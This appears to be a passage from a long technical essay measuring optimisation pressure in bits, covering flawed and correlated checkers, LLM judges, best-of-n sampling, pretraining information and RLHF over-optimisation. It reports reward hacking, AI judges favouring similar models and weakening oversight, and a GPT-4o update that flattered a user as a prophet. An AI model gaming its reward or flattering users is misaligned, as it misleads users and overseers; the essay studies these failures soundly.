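| Candidates drawn | Success with a perfect checker | Success when it accepts 1 bad candidate in 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.3% | 6.5% |
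| 1,000 | 62% | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 11.1% |

With few draws, the flawed checker does almost as well as the perfect one, because the main difficulty is drawing a good candidate. By 1,000 draws, the flawed checker has reached its ceiling, and the success rate has risen from one in 1,024 to one in nine, a gain of 6.8 bits. This is slightly below 7 because the formula is for odds, while the 6.8 bits are calculated from probabilities.

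Rejecting good candidates does less harm than accepting bad ones. A checker that rejects half of the good candidates loses one bit. If it never accepts a bad candidate, the only effect is that the search needs about twice as many draws.

The 2022 thread contained a version of this argument. Steinhardt had described the pessimistic view as 10^50 bad plans for each good one, and a commenter replied that any test for harm will sometimes pass a harmful plan. If it passes one harmful plan in a million, 10^44 harmful plans still pass for each good one. If there were only 100 bad plans for each good one, the same test would leave 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. A test with this error rate supplies 19.9 bits, which is well above the 6.6 bits needed in the second case but far below the 166 needed in the first. This answers Steinhardt's original question, why the rarity of good plans should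 matter to someone who can recognise them.

Steinhardt objected that the same argument would limit anyone whose test errs one time in 128 to 7 bits, but people get many more in practice by double-checking their answers and combining several sources of information.

### Repeated and varied checks

Steinhardt is right if the checks make independent mistakes, because their ratios then multiply and their bits add. Twenty-four independent checks worth 7 bits each supply 168 bits. If a sampler draws 10^50 harmful plans for every good one, the plans that pass all 24 checks will include nearly four good ones for every harmful one. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the bits required, so checking is limited by the resources available. But a blind sampler would still have to draw about 10^50 plans to find a good one.

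The commenter replied that the checks would not be independent, and guessed that the number of checks needed would grow faster than linearly with the number of bits. A small calculation suggests that the problem can be worse. Suppose each check on its own passes one harmful plan in 128, but one harmful plan in 1,024 has a flaw that none of the checks can detect. Suppose also that the checks make their other mistakes independently and accept every good plan.

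| Checks that a plan must pass | Bits if all mistakes are independent | Bits with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 14 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 21 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 70 | 10.0 |

Only an eighth of each check's mistakes come from the shared blind spot, but almost everything that wrongly passes two checks does so because of it. Adding more checks of the same kind can never bring the total above 10 bits. Adding a single check that detects the flaw the others miss would raise that limit, so whether the checks differ matters more than how many there are.

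*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random wrong choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and similar sizes. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

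Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that removes the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Models also gave better marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family to be right, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the smaller model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test, and Llama 51 per cent. Such a checker is most likely to accept bad answers from models that resemble it.

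Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges err independently, each 8 per cent of the time, both are wrong in 0.64 per cent of cases, and the second judge adds 3.5 bits. With the measured overlap, both are wrong in about 5 per cent of cases, and the second judge adds only about 0.65 bits.

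Larger panels don't remove the overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.2, independent votes. Unlimited judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

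Effective votes measure how much averaging reduces noise, which isn't the same as selection bits. Kohli also reports that when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent. A single judge was right about 68 per cent of the time, so unanimity raised the odds of a correct answer by a little over 2 bits instead of about 12. Some of the errors are debatable, because Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and those people disagreed on many of the questions.

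Choosing judges that differ more can help, but it may mean using worse judges. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models and small open-weight models shared few errors, and adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier models alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss, with fifteen models reaching 84.3 per cent by majority vote while the best of them scored 90.5 per cent alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so the vote often went against the right answer.

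Extra checks sometimes add bits. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers to two sets of questions, and compared the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On competition maths, one verdict accepted 93.1 per cent of right answers and 50.7 per cent of wrong ones, which is worth 0.88 bits. The majority accepted 95.5 and 53.4 per cent, worth 0.84 bits. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and the majority was even more likely than a single verdict to accept these. On graduate-level science questions, though, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 per cent more right ones, a gain of about half a bit.

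These results support the commenter's view of panels of language models that all read the same text and answer the same question. Steinhardt's "multiple sources of information" could also include a laboratory experiment or a mathematical proof, and mistakes in those have different causes from the models' mistakes. None of these studies measured how many bits such a combination supplies.

### Experiments with flawed checkers

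Imperfect checkers are convenient to study in programming, because researchers can check the same code with a few tests or with many. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of varying ability attempt the tasks in two programming benchmarks, usually 200 times per task on one and 50 on the other. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests on the accepted programs to see which were correct.

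Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger tests more often. For several models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy that GPT-4o, then a leading model, reached with one. The researchers calculated the best limit on attempts if a correct program earns one point and an accepted but faulty one loses four. For all four models in this comparison, the limit was five or fewer, even ignoring the computation used.

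Later attempts are riskier, even though each is independent of the ones before, because models solve the easy tasks early and correct programs are rare on the tasks still unsolved after many attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect for maths problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one in 1,000 wrong answers. If it accepts one answer in 100 on some problem, about 10 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts one in 500, half are wrong, and if it accepts one in 900, 90 per cent are wrong. When human experts re-examined accepted answers, they also found a higher share of wrong ones on problems that had needed more attempts.

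The number of bits a checker supplies also depends on which model it checks, so an engineer can't assume that an error rate measured on one model will hold for the next. Iyengar reanalysed the programs from one of the benchmarks and found that the original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o. If the tests accept every correct program, they supply 6.1 bits for Vicuna but only 1.7 for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, because GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that its accepted programs are still more often correct.

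Many systems return the answer with the highest score rather than accepting or rejecting each one. Extra draws can then make the result worse. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and scores higher than any right answer. The best of ten draws is right 99 per cent of the time. The best of 1,000 is right only 37 per cent of the time, because the sample usually includes at least one of these high-scoring wrong answers, and the best of 10,000 is almost never right.

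Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can deteriorate in this way, and they observed it in practice. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per question from a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and scored them with four reward models, which are networks that predict how good an answer is. With 8,192 draws per question on primary-school maths problems, the smallest reward model picked answers whose accuracy was 5.6 per cent lower than that of a single draw, while the largest picked answers whose accuracy was 13.1 per cent higher.

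Huang and colleagues also designed a method that avoids the decline. It accepts each draw with a probability that rises with its score, and a separate setting limits how far the results move from the model's ordinary answers. With the smallest reward model, accuracy was 0.9 per cent above a single draw instead of 5.6 per cent below. With the largest, the method did slightly worse than best-of-n, gaining 12.4 per cent.

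No method of this kind can remove the ceiling, however. Huang and colleagues prove that for any way of choosing among the model's answers there are cases where the loss, compared with an ideal choice, is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the average squared error of the scores on the model's ordinary answers and C measures how rare the ideal answers are. If the ideal is to give only right answers and one answer in 100 is right, C is 100. With ε = 0.02 and quality measured from 0 to 1, the loss can then be at least 0.05. If only one answer in 10,000 is right, it can be at least 0.5. The number of draws doesn't appear in the bound. It describes the worst case, so a particular checker may do much better, but it shows that a small average error can become a large one when the search looks for rare answers.

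### Which limit comes first

If a checker never accepts a bad candidate, the only remaining limit on repeated sampling is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the bits of optimisation. Stroebl and colleagues give a program that checks mathematical proofs as an example of such a checker.

Any checker that sometimes accepts bad candidates puts a fixed ceiling on the optimisation pressure that sampling can supply, and the search often reaches that ceiling long before the money runs out. At a tenth of a cent per answer, 1,000 draws cost one dollar, and by then the checker that passes one bad candidate in 128 has supplied nearly all the pressure it can. Another $8.6 million would pay for 33 bits of sampling but leave the success rate at 11 per cent.

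If only one plan in 8.6 billion is good, a checker must pass no more than about one bad plan in 8.6 billion for an accepted plan to be as likely good as bad. Such reliability would be hard to establish by testing. If a checker makes no mistakes on n bad plans, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n, so the test would need some 26 billion plans already known to be bad. A proof checker doesn't need such a test, because its reliability follows from its rules.

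The ceiling comes from the particular checker, or from a set of checkers with the same blind spot, so it isn't by itself a fundamental obstacle. Another commenter in the 2022 thread pointed out that checking only has to be good enough to find the plans people need, and those may be far more common than one in 10^50.

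## Pretraining on text

Repeated sampling comes to require a lot of compute because a checker that only accepts or rejects whole answers provides no information about how to improve them. In pretraining, the text supplies the right continuation at every step, and the training loss measures how well the model predicted it. One pass over a large body of text can therefore supply billions of bits, although few of them may be relevant to any particular behaviour the designers want.

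### Bits per token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the loss at that position is

loss = log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p bits.

If a model gives the actual next token probability p, sampling from the model produces that token once in every 1/p draws on average. The loss on that token, log₂(1/p), is therefore the number of bits of selection needed to make it certain. A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 gives the whole phrase a probability of 1/64, for a total loss of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

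The loss also gives partial credit, which Habryka doubted reviewers could do for long plans. If the right token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still almost never write it, but its loss on that token falls from about 20 bits to 10. The training software calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, then changes all the parameters together.

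Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tracks how loss falls during training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's about 100,000, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 16 bits per token. Accounting for how common each token is lowers the loss to about 11 bits. Using the preceding text as well lowers it to about 3 bits, and the model spends most of its training near that level.

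### Structure and noise

These numbers are feedback bits, and a model can't learn from all of them. It can learn that a phone number follows the words "call me on", but not which number a stranger will give. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define the division between the two. Among all programs that run within a given time limit, they take the one that minimises

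length of the program + expected bits needed to describe the data with its predictions.

The first term is the learnable structure, called epiplexity, and the second is the noise. Copying random digits into the program doesn't reduce the total, because it adds as much to the first term as it removes from the second.

They illustrated the division with rows of 64 black or white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. A language model saw the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under one rule, the loss fell quickly to its minimum because there was little to learn. Under another, rule 30, it never fell. Under a third, it kept falling slowly as the model picked up more regularities, and only this rule produced a lot of structure. Rule 30 involves no chance, and a program with enough time could calculate every cell, so what counts as noise depends on the learner's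 computing power.

Most of the information in natural data is noise. Finzi and colleagues compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. The web text had the most structure and the images the least, but structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

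### The area under the loss curve

Data compression gives one way to estimate how much a model has learned. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the first batch of text, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that batch. Both then train on the batch, which keeps their networks identical, and go on to the next. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained model, and the message is as long as the area under the loss curve. Sending the same text with the final model's predictions would have taken fewer bits. The difference is the area between the loss curve and its final level, and it is an estimate of the information in the model.

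Suppose the loss on five successive tokens is 11, 7, 5, 4 and 3 bits. Encoding them takes 30 bits in total. At the final loss of 3 bits per token, it would have taken 15, so the model learned an estimated 15 bits.

Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied this kind of code to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). They encoded the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of the uncompressed length.

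For a large language model, the openly documented Chinchilla can serve as an example. DeepMind trained it in 2022, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and published a formula for how loss varies with the number of parameters N and tokens D. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues use, it is

loss = 1.69 + (4.91 × 10⁷/N)^0.339 + (1.49 × 10⁹/D)^0.285 nats per token.

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters, about 2.44 bits. The formula gives these values for a model of Chinchilla's size:

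| Tokens read | Loss per token, in bits | Excess over the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.18 | 1.41 |
| 10 billion | 3.40 | 0.63 |
| 100 billion | 3.00 | 0.23 |
| 1.4 trillion | 2.77 | 0 |

Adding up the excess over all tokens gives

area = (0.285/0.715) × (1.49 × 10⁹)^0.285 × (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.715 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁰ nats,

or 114 billion bits. That is 1.6 bits per parameter and only 0.08 bits per token. The whole message would take about 4 trillion bits, so some 97 per cent of it describes the particular text and 3 per cent the model. The formula was fitted to the final losses of many separate runs, so treating it as the loss curve of one run is an approximation.

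The area can exceed the information the model has learned, because slow learning adds to it. If a coin always lands heads, and a learner gives heads a probability of one half for 1,000 tosses before learning this, the area is 1,000 bits, though the learner has discovered only one simple fact. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that the expected area is an upper bound on the information in the trained weights, but only for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They tested the idea on image classifiers. A language model with a loss of 2.8 bits per token is far from meeting that condition.

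Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, count more strictly. A student model proposes random batches of text, and a teacher model that is slightly ahead picks one for the student to train on. A receiver can generate the same proposals, so a sender only has to transmit which one the teacher picked. This takes about as many bits as the KL divergence of the teacher from the student. The total was roughly 1 bit per parameter for language models with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and the number of bits per parameter fell as the models grew. At 1 bit per parameter, a model of Chinchilla's size would hold 70 billion bits.

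The method also shows why pretraining takes so much less compute than selecting from samples. One bit per parameter at 20 tokens per parameter is 0.05 bits per token, or 50,000 bits for a batch of a million tokens. Finding a suitable batch by sampling from the student would take around 2^50,000 draws. Qiu and colleagues avoid this in their measurements by sampling directly from the teacher, and ordinary pretraining avoids it because people have already written the text.

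### Local volume

A more direct way to count the bits is to estimate the probability that random weights would behave like the trained model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, usually a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the size of the region where the behaviour stays nearly the same. The local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution would fall in that region, and its negative base-2 logarithm is the number of bits.

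For Pythia 31M, a small open language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits needed to store each parameter at full precision. Some of the excess comes from using the starting distribution as the baseline, because weights that training has pushed far outside their usual starting range are very improbable under it.

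The method also tends to overstate the bits, because it underestimates the volume. In a space with a million dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1 per cent further contributes about 10^4,321 times as much volume. A few rare, long directions therefore make up nearly all of the volume, and a sample of 100 or 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose used records from the training process to aim at flatter directions, where the behaviour changes more slowly. This raised their volume estimates considerably, but they don't know how far those estimates still are from the true volume. A large overestimate of the volume is very unlikely, so the 1.2 billion is best read as an upper bound on the bits. The method also counts only the region around the original network, though regions elsewhere in the space may contain networks with the same behaviour. For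 example, swapping two of a network's internal units changes its weights but not its function.

The result also depends on how similar the behaviour has to be. In the experiments on Pythia, the volume shrank roughly in proportion to the KL divergence cutoff raised to the power of half the number of parameters. Making the cutoff four times smaller therefore adds one bit per parameter, or 31 million bits.

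### How much the weights can store

Storage capacity also limits what a model can retain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences. These have no structure, so a model can reduce its loss only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers measured how many fewer bits it took to describe the sequences with the trained model than without it, and repeated the test with larger datasets until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences.

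Across the models, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Doubling the precision added only 9 per cent, so a model's file size is a poor guide to how much information it holds. The result also depends on the setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for small models that memorised random labels.

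For a model of Chinchilla's size, the measurements compare as follows:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Bits for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 252 billion |
| Area under the loss curve | 1.6 | 114 billion |
| Record of the teacher's choices (Qiu and colleagues) | about 1 | 70 billion |

The first and last rows extrapolate from much smaller models. Even so, the three figures are within a factor of four of one another, and Chinchilla could plausibly hold everything the area suggests it learned.

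For a small model trained on much more text, the area can exceed the number of bits the model can store. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla's formula gives an area of about 620 billion bits, or 78 per parameter, but the entire model takes up only 256 billion bits at 32-bit precision. The area formula doesn't account for the number of parameters or subtract what the model learns and later forgets. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their count also includes forgotten information.

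Ord used capacity to check his figure of about 3 bits per token. He took GPT-4 to have about 10¹² parameters, which hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits at full precision, and 10¹³ tokens of training text. Dividing one by the other gives 3 bits of capacity per token. Ord was surprised that the match was so close, since it would mean that the model stored nearly everything the text revealed. With measured storage instead of raw precision, the match disappears:

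| Bits stored per parameter | GPT-4 | Chinchilla | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (raw precision) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.017 |
| 3.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.0019 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0011 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

*Bits of capacity per token of training text*

GPT-4's weights could hold at most about a tenth of the 3 bits. The other two columns show that even the match at raw precision was a coincidence, because it depends on how many tokens the developer chose to use per parameter. Ord's 3 bits is still a fair estimate of how much a token reveals, and he uses it that way when comparing pretraining with reinforcement learning. But a model retains far less than that, because most of the 3 bits is noise.

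### Text, compute and money

Under Chinchilla's formula, the number of bits learned grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.715, so learning ten times as many bits takes 25 times as much text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If the model grows in proportion to the text, compute rises by a factor of about 630, from Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ operations to 3.7 × 10²⁶. Compute rises faster than the number of bits learned, but far more slowly than in blind sampling.

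Finzi and colleagues show that, under formulas of this kind, the amount of structure a model can extract from a fixed dataset approaches a limit, however much compute it uses. The limit depends on the size of the dataset. For 15 trillion tokens, it is the 620 billion bits that Llama 3 8B was too small to hold. Ten times as much text would raise the limit about fivefold.

Repeating text is a poor substitute for new text. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens and calculated a guaranteed upper limit on its loss on new text. The limit was lowest after about one pass. After that, the model's stored information grew faster than its training loss fell, which suggests memorisation. But the limit can rise while actual performance still improves, so this doesn't show that a second pass is useless.

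Computation can also produce new training data. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. This works when a program can generate examples and score them. Computation can't reveal facts that someone has to observe, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

Cost has already slowed the growth of pretraining. Ord reports that OpenAI increased pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. If that increase was in compute, Chinchilla's formula implies about 140 times as many learned bits. OpenAI increased pretraining another tenfold for GPT-4.5 but soon retired the model, and by October 2025 the leading companies had shifted their effort towards reinforcement learning. A company may reasonably decide that another tenfold increase isn't worth the price, but that decision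 doesn't show that pretraining has reached a limit.

None of these limits is a fundamental obstacle to supplying thousands of bits. At Chinchilla's average of 0.08 bits per token, 1,000 bits take about 12,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. The finite stock of human writing caps what a model can learn from human writing alone, but that cap is hundreds of millions of times higher than 1,000 bits.

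### What the bits select for

Those bits make a model better at predicting text, which is different from making it write good plans. Tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would match a given one-page plan of 500 tokens with a probability of about one in 2^8,000. A pretrained model with a loss of 2.77 bits per token gives a typical page of that length a probability of about one in 2^1,400. Pretraining has therefore made such a page about 2^6,600 times more likely, a gain of 6,600 bits, which is well into the range Steinhardt thought might be necessary. But it has made a harmful plan in equally ordinary prose more likely by about the same factor.

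Suppose that one in 1,024 of the plans people write for some task is good. A model that predicts their writing perfectly will produce good plans at the same rate, so it would need another 10 bits of selection to produce a good plan every time. Further pretraining on the same kind of text can't supply those bits, because a model that favoured good plans would predict the text less well. The model may have learned to tell good plans from bad ones, but pretraining doesn't train it to write good ones more often than people do.

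The average loss also doesn't show whether a model has learned a particular behaviour. If the behaviour affects one token in a million, raising the probability of the right token from 1/1,024 to 1/2 supplies 9 bits each time, but lowers the average loss by only 0.000009 bits per token. A model could lose that skill and keep the same average loss by predicting commas slightly better. As Ord notes, much of the text on the internet has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, and the loss gives each token of it the same weight as a token of a medical textbook.

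Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The second format was harder to predict and gave the model more structure to learn. After further training on specific tasks, the model trained on it was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving puzzles.

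More bits can even accompany worse behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on their ordinary training images, but the second did worse on new ones. The second also had a smaller local volume, and therefore more bits.

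## Training on human judgements

A pretrained model writes good plans about as often as people do. Making good plans more common requires some signal of which plans are good, and chatbot developers have relied heavily on people to compare answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which taught a simulated robot to do backflips and which Steinhardt proposed for finding rare plans. Comparisons of short answers are cheap enough to supply tens of thousands of bits of feedback. The harder problems are that training pushes the model towards answers unlike any that people have judged, and that people sometimes prefer the worse answer.

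### From comparisons to a trained model

For a language model, people mark the better of two sampled answers, and a reward model learns to give every answer a score r that predicts these choices. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 1.2 points gives 77 per cent. The score is a proxy reward, meaning a measurable quantity that training raises in place of what the designers want. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model to maximise

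average score − β × KL divergence from the original model.

The second term, the KL penalty, is meant to keep the model's answers similar to those that people compared. If training found the exact maximum, it would multiply each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β = 0.5, if one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's would be multiplied by 7.4.

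As training changes the model, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. The Pong agents went wrong for this reason. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this distribution shift as a central concern of RLHF.

### How many bits the comparisons carry

If a comparison is right with probability p, and its errors are random, it carries on average at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

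For p = 0.77 this is 0.22 bits. LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, published a dataset of about 140,000 human preferences in 2025. The number of bits it could hold depends on how reliable the votes are:

| How often a comparison is right | Bits per comparison | Bits in 140,000 comparisons | Comparisons needed for 100,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 140,000 | 100,000 |
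| 90% | 0.53 | 74,000 | 188,000 |
| 77% | 0.22 | 31,000 | 450,000 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 1,000 | 14 million |

At 77 per cent accuracy, this dataset could hold about 31,000 bits, which is within Steinhardt's range of 1,000 to 100,000. Reaching the top of that range would take about 450,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, these would take 37,500 hours, or about three months for a team of 75. It is therefore feasible to collect enough comparisons when people can judge the answers quickly. At Habryka's ten hours per judgement, the same number would take about 2,250 working years.

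These figures are upper limits, because the results of some comparisons are predictable and votes about recipes reveal little about which cancer research to fund. The formula also assumes that errors are random and average out over enough comparisons. If most reviewers make the same mistake, more votes increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training heavily optimises a model against a learned reward. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.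 They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

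| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats (9 bits), which takes about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

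One test question was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a reward model of only 12 million parameters, the top-scoring answer out of ten was a sponge. The top answer out of 100 was a tornado, which scored much higher than the sponge on the small model but much lower on the gold model. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Even the gold model thus makes errors on riddles, and the experiment doesn't measure them. In ordinary RLHF, the corresponding errors are those of the human reviewers.

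Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range that the reward model learned from. If longer answers are better throughout its training data, it may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. A reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons predicted the results of new ones barely better than chance, with a loss about 0.01 bits per comparison lower than random guessing. Training on the same 2,000 four times made almost no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons increased the improvement over guessing to about 0.055 bits.

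Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if k rounds of fresh comparisons each cover an equal share of the distance d, and if α and β stay the same throughout:

true reward = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Under these assumptions, the highest achievable reward with k rounds is k times as large as with one, the same advantage as in the staged search for a plan. The peak would then be a limit on what one reward model can supply, and the resources needed to go further would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The experiments did not test this prediction, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

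### What later work found

Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods, which train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treated GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same pattern across methods and model sizes, sometimes before training has completed one pass through the comparisons.

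Over-optimisation has also affected products. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot so flattering that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that comparisons can reinforce such behaviour if reviewers give too much weight to a supportive or confident tone. He considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because a learned score never fully captures what users want. This is a good reason to expect response quality to peak when training against any fixed reward model, but it doesn't settle how much further a series of new reward models could improve it.

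Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

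σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so the learner can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. The best of m draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, which is where the logarithm comes from.

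Even if every answer is relevant (p = 1), 300,000 comparisons can support only 13.3 nats, or 19 bits, of useful movement away from the baseline. Reaching 33 bits would take 4.3 billion comparisons, and each further bit would double that number. In this model, a dataset can contain tens of thousands of feedback bits and still support fewer than 20 bits of useful movement.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then took the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in ln M accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the experiment supports logarithmic growth more firmly than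 the exact square root. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

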